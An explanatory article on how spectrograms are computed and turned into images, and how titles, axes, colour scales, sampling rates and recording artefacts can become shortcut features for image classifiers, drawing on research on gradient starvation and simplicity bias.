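# Spurious correlations and shortcut features in image models trained on spectrograms

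## How a recording becomes an image, and what a shortcut is

A spectrogram is an array of numbers giving the strength of each frequency in a signal at each moment. People usually view it as an image, with time running from left to right and frequency upwards. According to *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues, 2026), the earliest spectrograms came from Bell Labs in the 1940s, where a machine drew them on paper with a stylus. Spectrograms are now the usual input for neural networks that classify sound, and because the array looks like a picture, researchers often use networks designed for photographs.

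A picture of a sound can contain things unrelated to the sound being classified, such as a title, axis numbers, a colour bar or the hum of a particular recorder. If any of these correlates with the label in the training data, a network can use it to classify the images and learn little about the sound. No published experiment seems to have measured how much a model relies on the title or axes of a spectrogram plot. Concern about them is based on theory, authors' accounts of how they prepared their images, and measurements from audio and other kinds of image.

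### From samples to an array

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure readings, or samples, often 22,050 per second. The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) turns this list into a spectrogram. It first cuts the list into short, overlapping frames, typically 10 to 30 milliseconds long for audible sound. It then multiplies each frame by a window, a smooth, hump-shaped curve that falls to zero or nearly zero at both ends, because an abrupt cut would spread energy into frequencies that the sound does not contain. The window reduces the samples near the edges of each frame, so the frames overlap to place a sample at the edge of one frame closer to the middle of another.

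A Fourier transform then breaks each windowed frame into pure oscillations and returns one complex number per frequency, which holds both strength and phase. Most spectrograms keep the strength (the magnitude) and discard the phase. A logarithm squeezes the values into a manageable range, since the loud parts of a recording can be thousands of times stronger than the faint ones. Each frame has now become a column of numbers, and the columns stacked side by side form the array. In the notation of AudioLabs' *STFT*, a teaching notebook by Meinard Müller and Frank Zalkow, the transform is

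$$X(m,k)=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n+mH)\,w(n)\,e^{-2\pi i k n/N}$$

Here x holds the samples, w is the window, N is its length, and H is the hop, the number of samples from the start of one frame to the start of the next. The index m counts frames and k counts frequencies. With a sampling rate of F samples per second, column m sits at mH/F seconds and row k at kF/N hertz. The value that goes into the array, in decibels, is

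$$S(m,k)=10\log_{10}\left(|X(m,k)|^2+\epsilon\right)$$

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite during silence.

A five-second recording at 22,050 samples per second contains 110,250 samples. A window of 2,048 samples, the default in the Python audio library librosa, lasts 93 milliseconds, and a hop of 512 samples moves it forward by 23 milliseconds. The transform of 2,048 real numbers has 2,048 coefficients, but the upper half mirrors the lower, so 1 + 2,048/2 = 1,025 rows remain, spaced about 10.8 hertz apart from 0 to 11,025 hertz. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, the number of columns is one plus the number of whole hops in the recording if the software pads both ends to centre the first window on the first sample. That gives 216 columns, compared with 212 without padding. The padded array has 1,025 by 216 values, or about 221,000,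 which is about twice the number of samples in the recording. A longer window would separate neighbouring frequencies better but blur the timing. The developers of librosa consider 2,048 samples good for music and recommend 512 for speech.

Many systems then regroup the rows on the mel scale, a scale of perceived pitch, so that steps that sound equal to a listener take up roughly equal height. A frequency of f hertz has the mel value 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700). The regrouping uses a bank of triangular filters, often 128 of them, which add up neighbouring rows. Each filter combines only a few rows near the bottom of the image but many near the top. With 128 filters, the example would shrink to 128 by 216.

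### Two routes into an image model

Image models are attractive mostly because they are already trained. In *From Sound to Images, Part 1*, Hoffman and Van Horn explain that their bird-identification tool could start from well-understood networks with weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained one of these networks, ResNet-50, to recognise 458 species from spectrograms. To their surprise, finer spectrograms lowered its performance. They suspect the cause is a mismatch between the size of the network's filters and the size of a meaningful piece of a spectrogram.

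The array can go into such a network directly. *Combining Textual and Spectral Features for Robust Classification of Pilot Communications* (2025) does this with pilots' radio calls. It uses the same sampling rate, window and hop as the example above on three-second clips, regroups the rows into 128 mel bands, rescales the values to lie between 0 and 1, and feeds the resulting 128-by-130 array to a convolutional network. A network for photographs expects three channels (red, green and blue), but a spectrogram has one. *AST* (2021), which introduced the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, handles this by averaging the network's input weights over the three colours, which has the same effect as copying the spectrogram into all three channels. When the array goes in directly, no plot is drawn, so the input has no title, axes or colour.

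The other route goes through a figure. A plotting library assigns a colour to every value in the array, draws axes around the result and writes a picture file. Another program opens the file, shrinks it to the size that the network accepts and passes on the pixels. The example code that beginners copy tends to add elements that are not part of the data. The code in the librosa documentation adds a title and a colour bar, and the AudioLabs notebook labels both axes. This route also loses detail. At the notebook's figure size of six inches by three, and 100 dots per inch, the picture is 300 pixels high. The axis labels take up some of that height, so the 1,025 frequency rows of the example would have to fit into fewer than 300 pixel rows.

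Several papers describe taking this route. *Automated detection of gibbon calls from passive acoustic monitoring data* (2024) plotted its spectrograms in the statistics language R, removed the axis labels and saved the images as JPEG files. *Single channel speech enhancement by colored spectrograms* (2023) stored coloured spectrograms on disk, loaded them again, resized them to 256 by 256 pixels and saved them a second time as JPEGs before training. *RF-Based Low-SNR Classification of UAVs Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), which identifies drones from their radio signals, notes that spectrogram images typically come with axes, ticks and labels whatever software produced them, and reports removing all of these first. These accounts don't establish how the labels would have affected a classifier.

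### Where unrelated content gets in

Content unrelated to the task can enter a spectrogram image through the plot margin, the rendering settings or the recording itself.

The plot area of a saved figure shows the time-frequency data. The plot margin is everything outside that area, including the title, axis and tick labels, colour bar and blank border. Only spectrograms saved as figures have this margin, and cropping removes it. In the worst case, a title made from the file name could print the class label in the image.

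Rendering settings are the choices that turn the array into pixels: colour map, colour range, axis limits, resolution and compression. They affect the plot area itself, so cropping doesn't remove their effects. The gibbon researchers plotted 0.5 to 1.6 kilohertz for grey gibbons and 0.5 to 3.0 kilohertz for crested gibbons. These ranges make sense for finding each kind's calls, but if one model had to tell the two kinds apart using those images, a tone of the same pitch would appear at a different height depending on the species, and the model could identify the species from the vertical scale alone. Using the array directly avoids most of these problems, though somebody still has to choose a reference level and a way to rescale the values.

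A recording carries traces of the microphone, the room, the background noise and the audio file format. These recording artefacts are in the samples before the spectrogram is computed, so both routes carry them, and a model can depend on them. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) investigates this problem in clinical speech datasets. Clip length can also leave a trace. The pilot study fills clips shorter than three seconds with zeros, which appear in a spectrogram as an empty strip. If one class happened to have shorter clips, the width of the strip would correlate with the class.

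So passing the spectrogram array directly to the model protects well against shortcuts in the image margin and fairly well against those introduced by rendering, but it does not remove shortcuts in the recording itself.

### Why a spectrogram is not a photograph

McLoughlin and colleagues warn that several assumptions built into networks for photographs fail on spectrograms. Both axes of a photograph measure space, so a cow is still a cow if it moves to another corner. In a spectrogram, moving a shape along the time axis changes only when the sound occurs, but moving it far along the frequency axis can turn it into a different sound. An object that looks bigger in a photograph is usually closer, whereas enlarging a shape in a spectrogram stretches both its duration and its range of frequencies. McLoughlin and colleagues therefore recommend carefully matching the scale between training and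 use. Changing the axis limits would break that match.

Two patches of matching texture at opposite corners of a photograph may well both be grass, but similar patches of a spectrogram at 0–50 hertz and at 16–18 kilohertz are unlikely to be related. Objects in a photograph also hide what is behind them, while sounds that occur together add up, so a hum and a bird call can occupy the same pixels. A person checking photographs for stray cues can see that the grass is not part of the cow, but it may take an expert to decide whether the animal or the equipment made a faint horizontal line across a spectrogram.

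Colour is the most arbitrary part. Each point in the array is a single number, and the colour map that turns it into red, green and blue values depends on the software and its version. MATLAB's default ran from blue through green and yellow to red until release R2014b changed it to a blue-green-yellow scale. The audio editor Audacity uses a scale from black through purple and orange to white. McLoughlin and colleagues see no logical justification for training on coloured spectrograms, which may triple the computation in a network's input stage. The drone study keeps its spectrograms in colour, arguing that colour depth preserves distinctive information.

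McLoughlin and colleagues have the stronger argument when the original array is available, since a colour map cannot add information to it. The drone researchers' caution makes more sense for someone starting from finished pictures, because a weak and a strong value can have the same brightness on a rainbow scale, and converting to grey would merge them. Either way, a default colour map that changes between versions is awkward for anyone who collects figures over several years. If the older figures belong mostly to one class, a model can use the palette to predict the class.

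### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and the label that holds in the collected data but not in the setting where people will use the model. A shortcut is a spuriously correlated feature that a trained model relies on. Finding spurious correlations in a dataset therefore doesn't prove that any given model uses one. The task signal is what the model is supposed to use instead, such as the bird's call.

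*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses a slightly different definition, which counts any correlation as spurious if the feature is irrelevant to the intended task. This includes correlations that exist in the world as well as in the dataset. Waterbirds spend more time on water, so a model that relies on the background will often be right outside the dataset too. Other correlations come only from how people gathered the data, as when every picture of a waterbird has a photographer's signature. Text in the margin of a spectrogram is of this second kind, since it isn't part of the recorded sound. Recording artefacts can be harder to classify, because background noise from a species' habitat is part of the world, while the hiss of the one recorder used there comes only from how the data was collected.

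Much of the literature calls the same problem the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that appeared to read, count and do sums by tapping its hoof. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none, and the horse's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was indeed not cheating. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse under different conditions. The horse tapped the number it was shown correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner also knew the number, but in only 8% of 49 tests when the questioner did not. With large blinders on, it answered correctly 89% of the time if it could still see the questioner and 6% of the time if it could not. It was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made without noticing when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst then controlled this cue deliberately. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent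 forward until he had counted 20, the horse tapped 20.

Partly removing a cue can make an observer think it never mattered. An earlier set of blinders had been too small, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether the horse had seen the questioner. It answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted such doubtful tests as blind, which would have put the horse's blind score at about 53%, high enough to look like real arithmetic.

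### Why a held-out test from the same collection misses it

The standard way to check a trained model is to set aside a random part of the data before training and measure accuracy on that part. This is an in-distribution test, meaning that the test data come from the same collection process as the training data, so any spurious correlation is still present. The test detects when a model has merely memorised its training examples, because memorised answers don't help on new ones. However, it cannot detect a shortcut, because a random split gives both parts the same mixture of labels and cues, so a rule based on the cue has the same expected accuracy on each.

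Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate a shortcut with a toy experiment. They trained a small, fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when the positions no longer matched the labels, because it had learned to classify by position. At least three rules fit the original pictures equally well (shape, position and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), so testing on more pictures of the same kind could not have shown which rule the network used.

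Distinguishing a shortcut from the intended solution requires an out-of-distribution test, on data in which the correlation is absent or reversed. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the position shortcut because of its architecture. Such a network could still learn shortcuts from spectrogram figures, though, because it responds to a pattern wherever it appears, and a printed word or a colour bar is a pattern.

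Suppose, hypothetically, that two classes have equally many figures, and that 95% of the figures in one class have a colour bar but only 5% in the other do. A model that only checks for the colour bar will score about 95% on the held-out figures. A model that uses the spectrogram of the sound itself and gets 90% right will score lower, so anyone choosing by held-out score will pick the colour-bar detector. If the colour bar is then removed from every figure, the detector will put them all in one class and be right half the time.

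## Why training favours an easy cue

Training can produce a colour-bar detector partly because nothing in the task forbids it. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out, a model receives only images and labels, with no statement of what makes a waterbird a waterbird, so any rule that fits the labels will do. Geirhos and colleagues add that a classifier needs only whatever separates the classes and can discard everything else about an object; some learned rules depend on a single pixel.

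Several rules usually fit the training data, and training ends up with one of them. Geirhos and colleagues compare the outcome to the principle of least effort in linguistics, by which speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane". How much effort a rule takes depends on the network's architecture, training data, loss function and optimiser. Researchers have tried to make this idea precise through theory and through experiments on synthetic data and photographs, but not yet on spectrogram plots.

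### A title and a signal in a model with two weights

Suppose that every spectrogram figure belongs to one of two classes, with label y equal to +1 or −1, and that two numbers describe each figure. The title feature x₁ always equals y. The task signal x₂ is fainter and less reliable: it equals 0.4y in 90% of figures and −0.4y in the other 10%. A logistic regression with no bias term computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts the score's sign. Training minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−y × score)), which is

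$$L(w_1,w_2)=0.9\log\left(1+e^{-(w_1+0.4w_2)}\right)+0.1\log\left(1+e^{-(w_1-0.4w_2)}\right)$$

Let p be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label when the signal agrees with the true one, and q the same probability when the signal disagrees. Then p = 1/(1 + e^(w₁+0.4w₂)) and q = 1/(1 + e^(w₁−0.4w₂)). Gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight in proportion to the downhill slope of the loss:

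$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1}=0.9p+0.1q,\qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2}=0.4\,(0.9p-0.1q)$$

At zero weights, p and q are both 0.5, so the slopes are 0.5 for the title and 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.16 for the signal. The signal's weight also multiplies a value of only 0.4, so after one step the title contributes about eight times as much to the score.

The title's slope is positive at any finite weights, so its weight grows without limit, but more and more slowly. The signal weight, w₂, grows only while q/p is below 9. Once the title weight is large, it cancels out of q/p, leaving roughly e^(0.8w₂), so the balance point, where q/p equals 9, is w₂ = ln(9)/0.8, or about 2.75. The balance point is higher early in training, but the signal weight is then far below it. With small steps from zero, the signal weight therefore rises toward 2.75 without passing it.

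| Title weight | Signal weight | Slope for title | Slope for signal | Approximate steps at a learning rate of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.076 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.0047 | 0.0010 | 200 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.000028 | 0.000003 | 35,000 |

If the titles are blank at test time, x₁ is zero and only the signal is left. Its weight is positive, so the model is right 90% of the time. If the titles are swapped, x₁ equals −y, and the model can classify a figure correctly only if 0.4w₂ exceeds w₁. A signal weight below 2.75 contributes less than 1.1, so any title weight above 1.1 guarantees an accuracy of zero. When training starts from zero weights, the signal weight never exceeds 0.32 of the title weight, so swapped titles give 0% accuracy from the first step onwards. Blanking and swapping are also practical tests for real models, and they can give very different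 results for the same model.

This result depends on the titles always being correct. If 5% of titles were wrong, independently of the signal, both weights would stop at finite values, ln(19) ≈ 2.94 for the title and ln(9)/0.4 ≈ 5.49 for the signal. The signal weight would be the same as if the figures had no titles, but a swapped title would still outweigh the signal, by 2.94 to 2.2.

### Gradient starvation

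In the table, the signal's slope falls from 0.16 to 0.001 by the time the title weight reaches 5, although the model has learned less than half the weight it would give the signal if there were no title. The model already classifies every figure correctly from the title, and correctly classified figures produce almost no gradient. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a closely related case, in which the most frequent features within a class slow the learning of rarer ones.

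*Gradient Starvation* (2020) generalises this. It assigns each feature a strength and measures how strongly the fully trained network responds to that feature. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the network's final response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength when the network is trained with cross-entropy (the loss used above) and a penalty on large weights. The proof treats a very wide network as a linear function of its weights, which is a considerable simplification.

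A small experiment in the same paper shows that a slight change in the data can lead a network to ignore one of its inputs. A network with 500 hidden units had to separate two classes of points in a plane. When the boundary had to curve, the network used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them by a narrow margin, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary. Geirhos and colleagues mention a parallel in animal learning called blocking, in which an animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fails to learn a second cue that predicts it equally well.

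Starvation can be harmless or even useful. If the dominant feature is still present when the network is used, as *Gradient Starvation* notes, a network that never learned the weaker features has fewer ways to overfit. The process can also reverse when some examples contradict the shortcut. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) found that, in a setting where a minority of examples did so, that minority produced roughly 9 to 17 times as much gradient as the others, because the network already classified the others with confidence. Some two-layer models could use these gradients to generalise, while one-layer models remained dependent on the shortcut, with the two sets of gradients pointing in nearly opposite directions throughout training. When a title always matches the label, there are no contradicting examples to counter the shortcut.

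### Simplicity bias, and signals that never form

The logistic model is given its signal feature, but a real network has to build a bird-call detector from pixels, layer by layer. It may never do so if using the title has already removed most of the loss. Accuracy with blank titles might then be at chance instead of 90%.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give good evidence that training can favour the simpler of two predictive features. They measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature. It needs one piece if the classes lie on either side of a point, and four if they alternate across five bands. They prove that when a network with one hidden layer is trained on a one-piece feature and a three-band feature, both perfectly predictive, it learns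 to classify by the one-piece feature. The weights on the three-band feature barely change from their random starting values.

Shah and colleagues trained four standard convolutional networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) on images that stack a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph, like a title above a plot. A zero always goes with a car, and a one with a truck. All four networks reached 100% accuracy, and their outputs hardly changed when the researchers replaced the photographs at random. GoogLeNet scored 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs also contained useful information.

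Networks can rely on an easy cue even when a more accurate one is available. In another of their datasets, a simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time and several complex features predicted it perfectly. Fully connected networks scored about 95% on the test data and fell to 50% when the researchers randomised the simple feature. When the researchers removed that feature before training, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%. The networks therefore had enough capacity and data to learn the complex features, but a search over learning rates and other training settings did not get them to do so while the simple feature was present.

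These are extreme results from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such demonstrations use semi-synthetic datasets because features are easier to define in them. They define simplicity bias rigorously and prove that it occurs in networks with one hidden layer. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) used the same digit-and-photograph task and, by picking out the dominant components in a spectral analysis of training, found networks that do use the photographs. Standard training on this task therefore often produces networks that completely ignore the harder half, but this can be avoided.

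Simplicity bias is also part of why networks work at all. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reviews evidence that networks favour simple functions even before training, and that this helps them generalise. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) describe the choice between simple and complex rules as a compression problem. The learner minimises the combined length of two descriptions, one of its rule and one of the labels that the rule fails to predict. With more data, a complex rule becomes worthwhile when it shortens the second description by more than it lengthens the first. The researchers report that neural networks changed features in the same order as an ideal compressor on a semi-synthetic benchmark. On this account, adding thousands more figures with perfectly informative titles would not help,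 because a rule based on the titles leaves no errors for a better rule to correct.

Retraining only the last layer cannot make a network use the signal feature if the earlier layers have not formed it. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) assumes that separate groups of neurons already detect the shortcut and the intended feature, which makes the competition between them easier to analyse. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a signal that is harder to form, since an XOR label depends on whether two inputs match and neither input is informative alone.

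### Predictive features and available features

A feature can be easy to use for reasons other than simplicity. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate predictivity, meaning how reliably a feature indicates the label, from availability, meaning how easily a network extracts it. They generate data from two hidden features, set the predictivity of each, and change availability by amplifying a feature or making it harder to extract with nonlinear transformations. They then compare the trained network's reliance on each feature with that of a statistically optimal classifier, so that sensible use of an informative cue does not count as bias.

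Networks with nonlinear units relied more on the more available feature when both were equally predictive, and sometimes when it was less predictive. Greater depth increased the bias. Linear models were relatively unbiased, which limits what the logistic example can show. In that example, the title has more influence in the long run because it is more predictive. If the titles were also right only 90% of the time, with independent errors, the title and the signal would have equal influence on the score by the end of training. The model would learn the signal more slowly because of its lower amplitude, but the final result would be the same.

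Hermann and colleagues derive an approximate rule for wide two-layer networks with ReLU units (which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero). The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplitude and μ is the distance of each class's mean from zero, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. By this rule, the less accurate feature would dominate if its amplitude were 24% higher. Because the derivation uses several approximations, the exact threshold is less reliable than the general finding that a higher amplitude can make the network favour a less accurate feature.

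Another experiment used images that each contained a circle and a square, with each shape's colour carrying one of the two features. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was less predictive. In photographs of birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour improved recognition of birds whose background pointed to the wrong class.

In spectrogram figures, the title may therefore be less available than a class-specific colour map, because the title covers few pixels and the colour map affects the whole plot area. But availability depends on more than size, and crisp black letters on white may be easy to detect at any size. No measurement has established which cue is more available. Availability is also hard to separate in practice from correlation with the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its measure of a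 shortcut's availability rose as the shortcut became more correlated with the label. When a dataset contained two shortcuts, the measure could miss the one that the network learned later.

### Marks in a fixed place, and the choice of architecture

A model can learn to detect a title or colour bar without learning to handle variation, because these have the same shape, contrast and position in every figure. A bird call varies in pitch, length and loudness, and other sounds can overlap it.

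Both common kinds of image network can use a mark printed at a fixed position in the image. A convolutional network can detect the mark anywhere because it slides the same small filters over the whole image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and usually adds a code for each patch's position. The mark always falls in the same patch, with the same position code, and the network's attention layers can pass that information to every other patch.

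A transformer should be able to use position alone, without any distinctive shape, more easily than a convolutional network can. Geirhos and colleagues rule out the stars-and-moons location shortcut for convolutional networks, but elsewhere they say only that convolution makes location harder to use. The weaker claim fits later evidence.

In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) inserted a white square of 4 by 4 pixels into training images, in a different place for each class. The square always looked the same, so only its location indicated the label. They trained convolutional networks, multilayer perceptrons (which connect every pixel to every unit in the next layer) and vision transformers on four datasets. Accuracy was nearly perfect on test images with the square but considerably lower on test images without it. The drop was largest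 for transformers with position codes, smaller for perceptrons and smallest for convolutional networks. Higher learning rates made it larger. They also planted a second kind of cue by changing the brightness of a fixed region according to the class.

This is a two-page student abstract, and it plots the accuracy gaps without stating their sizes. It is also inconsistent about transformers without position codes. Its opening summary describes them as especially dependent on the shortcut, but its results place them close to convolutional networks. The finding that convolutional networks are less susceptible is more consistent, but it concerns a cue defined by location alone, whereas titles that spell out the class also differ in shape. The four networks that ignored Shah and colleagues' photographs were all convolutional.

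### Frequency shortcuts

A shortcut can be a pattern of spatial detail rather than a visible object. Some researchers describe shortcuts by frequency, which here refers to that detail and not to pitch. Low spatial frequencies are gradual changes, such as shading across a picture, and high ones are fine texture and sharp edges. Steady whistles at 100 hertz and 10,000 hertz can appear on a spectrogram as equally thin lines, with the same amount of fine detail despite their different pitches.

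Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, tested the common belief that networks learn low spatial frequencies first. They generated four datasets of small images, each with one class confined to a single frequency band. The networks learned that class first in every dataset, even when its band was the highest. The frequencies they learned early depended on which ones separated the classes best. The researchers then removed two of the four bands from the test images. In some cases the networks still recognised a class that normally contained all four, with accuracy changing by about one percentage point. In other cases accuracy fell by 9 or 18 points, so the effect depends on the data.

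In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) later searched the full ImageNet collection for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a model to recognise a class. They found such sets for both convolutional networks and transformers. The sets mostly corresponded to textures, and they helped models on new test images that kept those textures but hurt them on sketches, cartoons and paintings. These frequencies might be part of the task signal, though, so the method finds candidate spurious cues but does not prove that any of them is spurious.

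The closest work to spectrograms is *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which covers images without a central object, such as tissue scans, textiles and ground surfaces, but no spectrograms. The models relied mainly on a few low frequencies, which the researchers attribute to background features such as shading and camera effects. Removing these frequencies from the training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10% on data of the same kind and by up to 40% on altered data. The researchers therefore use "shortcut" more broadly than usual, since relying on this one also lowered the ordinary test score.

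In a spectrogram figure, a tinted background or wide border would consist mostly of low spatial frequencies, whereas title letters and tick marks contain fine detail. A filter could therefore weaken one cue and leave the other readable. Şirin and colleagues found that lower image resolution increased dependence on low frequencies, which is a reason for caution about shrinking saved figures to a network's input size.

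## What spectrogram studies say about titles, axes and colour scales

Resizing a saved figure to fit a network's input size shrinks its labels but rarely removes them. The plotting software's settings determine how much of the image the labels take up and how large their text is when it reaches the network.

### A default figure in pixels

By default, Matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library, saves a figure as a 640 by 480 pixel image (6.4 by 4.8 inches at 100 dots per inch). The plot area runs from 12.5% to 90% of the width and from 11% to 88% of the height, so it measures 496 by about 370 pixels. It covers about 60% of the image, and the margin takes up the other 40%.

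If a program resizes this picture to 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the plot area shrinks to about 174 by 172 pixels. The 10-point font of the tick labels shrinks from about 14 pixels high to about 6, which leaves each digit about 5 pixels high and 3 wide. A person would struggle to read the digits, but they are still distinct patterns. The filters in the first layer of ResNet-50 cover 7 by 7 pixels, so a whole digit fits inside one.

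A figure's margin can become a shortcut only when something in it varies with the class. A margin that is identical in every figure wastes pixels but contains no information about the class.

### Titles and file names

Plotting code often prints the class name above a spectrogram to help human readers. MathWorks' *Investigate Spectrogram Classifications Using LIME*, a tutorial from the company that makes MATLAB, generates four kinds of simulated signal and displays examples with the class name as the title. The tutorial trains its network on the bare arrays, which don't include the titles. But anyone who trained on saved copies of the displayed figures would be including the correct label in every image.

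A network could use such a title without recognising the words. "Helicopter" is more than twice as long as "rain", so the length of the dark streak above the plot would be enough to separate the two classes.

A title made from a file name can be a clue to the class even if it doesn't name it. León Du’Mottuchi and Creanza (2025), in *The role of learned song in the evolution and speciation*, compared the songs of two closely related North American birds, the Spotted towhee and the Eastern towhee, using recordings from the public archives Xeno-canto and the Macaulay Library. Their identifiers begin with XC for Xeno-canto recordings, which are generally mp3 files, and with ML for Macaulay Library recordings, which are generally wav files. Mp3 files were overrepresented among the Spotted towhees. The researchers don't report using the identifiers as titles, but if somebody had, the letters XC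 would probably have been a clue to the Spotted towhee.

### Clip length and sampling rate

Tick labels depend on the range of each axis, which often depends on how the recording was made. Matplotlib's default labels are whole seconds (0, 1, 2 and so on) for a plot that runs from 0 to 5 seconds, but half seconds (0.0, 0.5, 1.0 and so on) for one that runs from 0 to 3 seconds. If one class had shorter clips, a model could identify it from the decimal points alone.

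Clip length affects the plot area too. *A Combined CNN Architecture for Speech Emotion Recognition* notes that longer recordings look more compressed along the time axis. A one-second call fills a third of the width in a three-second clip but only a fifth in a five-second clip, so the shape of the sound would still be a cue to clip length if the axis labels were removed.

Researchers can avoid this by giving all clips the same length. *Seeing isn't Hearing* (2025), which tests whether models can identify spoken words from spectrograms, pads or cuts every clip to 1.5 seconds to keep its figures consistent. Iyer, Kemp and colleagues (2023), in *A machine learning method to process voice samples*, also trimmed their recordings to 1.5 seconds, to make the images directly comparable. Each was a telephone recording of a person with or without Parkinson's disease holding the vowel "ah". In a separate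 classifier they built from measured voice features, the duration of the vowel was among the most important features. Without trimming, the image network could have used duration as well.

The frequency axis of an ordinary spectrogram extends up to half the sampling rate, called the Nyquist frequency. Suppose a laboratory recorded one class at 16 kilohertz and another at 44.1 kilohertz, then plotted both with a linear frequency axis and Matplotlib's default settings. After resizing to 224 by 224 pixels, the figures would differ as follows.

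| | Recordings at 16 kHz | Recordings at 44.1 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the frequency axis | 8,000 Hz | 22,050 Hz |
| Interval between labels | 1,000 Hz | 2,500 Hz |
| Highest label | 8000 | 20000 |
| Distance between labels | 21.6 pixels | 19.6 pixels |
| Height of a 1,000 Hz tone above the time axis | 21.6 pixels | 7.8 pixels |

Cropping the margin would remove the labels, but the tone would still appear at different heights. Converting the 16-kilohertz recordings to 44.1 kilohertz would align the two axes, but these recordings contain nothing above 8,000 hertz, so the top 64% of each plot would be almost empty. Converting the other class down to 16 kilohertz avoids that problem but discards every sound above 8,000 hertz.

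*Automated detection of gibbon calls from passive acoustic monitoring data* had a milder version of this problem. Its training data was recorded at 16 kilohertz for grey gibbons in Malaysia and 32 kilohertz for crested gibbons in Cambodia. The researchers converted everything to 16 kilohertz before plotting to make the resolution comparable, but the two species' plots still had different frequency ranges. A 1-kilohertz tone would appear 45% of the way up a grey gibbon's plot and 20% of the way up a crested gibbon's plot.

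Some of their models distinguished between grey gibbons, crested gibbons and noise, and the paper doesn't describe a separate set of images for these models. A network could have used the vertical scale to rule out one species, but the scale would have helped little in separating calls from noise if the noise clips from each site used that site's range. The two species live in different places, so the scale would still match the species when the researchers used the models at their own sites. The correlation would become spurious only if somebody plotted both species on the same scale.

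León Du'Mottuchi and Creanza converted their recordings to a sampling rate of 44.1 kilohertz. For their image network, they also filtered out sound below 1,000 hertz and above 10,000 hertz. The upper cutoff removes much of the high-frequency range that might be visibly empty in older or lower-quality recordings.

### Colour bars and a plot area that moves

A colour bar shows which value each colour represents. By default, Matplotlib stretches the colour map from the smallest value in each array to the largest. Doubling a recording's amplitude raises almost all the values in its spectrogram by about 6 decibels, and the automatic range rises with them. The plot area therefore keeps the same colours, and the change in loudness appears only in the numbers beside the colour bar. If the programmer fixes the range instead, those numbers stay the same and the colours in the plot area change.

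Iyer and colleagues divided each spectrogram by its own maximum, so every recording peaked at 0 decibels. This removes differences in overall loudness from the colours and the colour bar. If the colour range were set automatically, its lower end would still depend on the quietest part of the recording, and so perhaps on background noise.

Equipment can easily produce such differences in loudness. Given the gains and microphone sensitivities listed in the gibbon study, the same sound would be about 12 decibels stronger in the Cambodian recordings than in the Malaysian ones. The study's plotting package, seewave, scales each spectrogram by its own maximum by default, which would remove this difference from the images.

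With Matplotlib's default settings, adding a colour bar also makes the spectrogram's plot area a fifth narrower. In the resized picture, the plot area's right edge moves from about pixel 202 to pixel 167. If only some figures have a colour bar, a network could detect this change in layout without using the bar's colours or numbers.

Wider tick labels can have a similar effect. By default, Matplotlib keeps the plot area in place however wide the labels are, but many scripts save figures with `bbox_inches="tight"`, which trims the picture to fit its contents. An extra digit in the frequency labels ("20000" instead of "8000") then makes the picture about 9 pixels wider. After resizing, the plot area starts about 3 pixels further to the right. If someone then cropped all the figures at the same coordinates, one class could keep a thin strip of white border on the left, which would identify the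 class even though the labels were gone.

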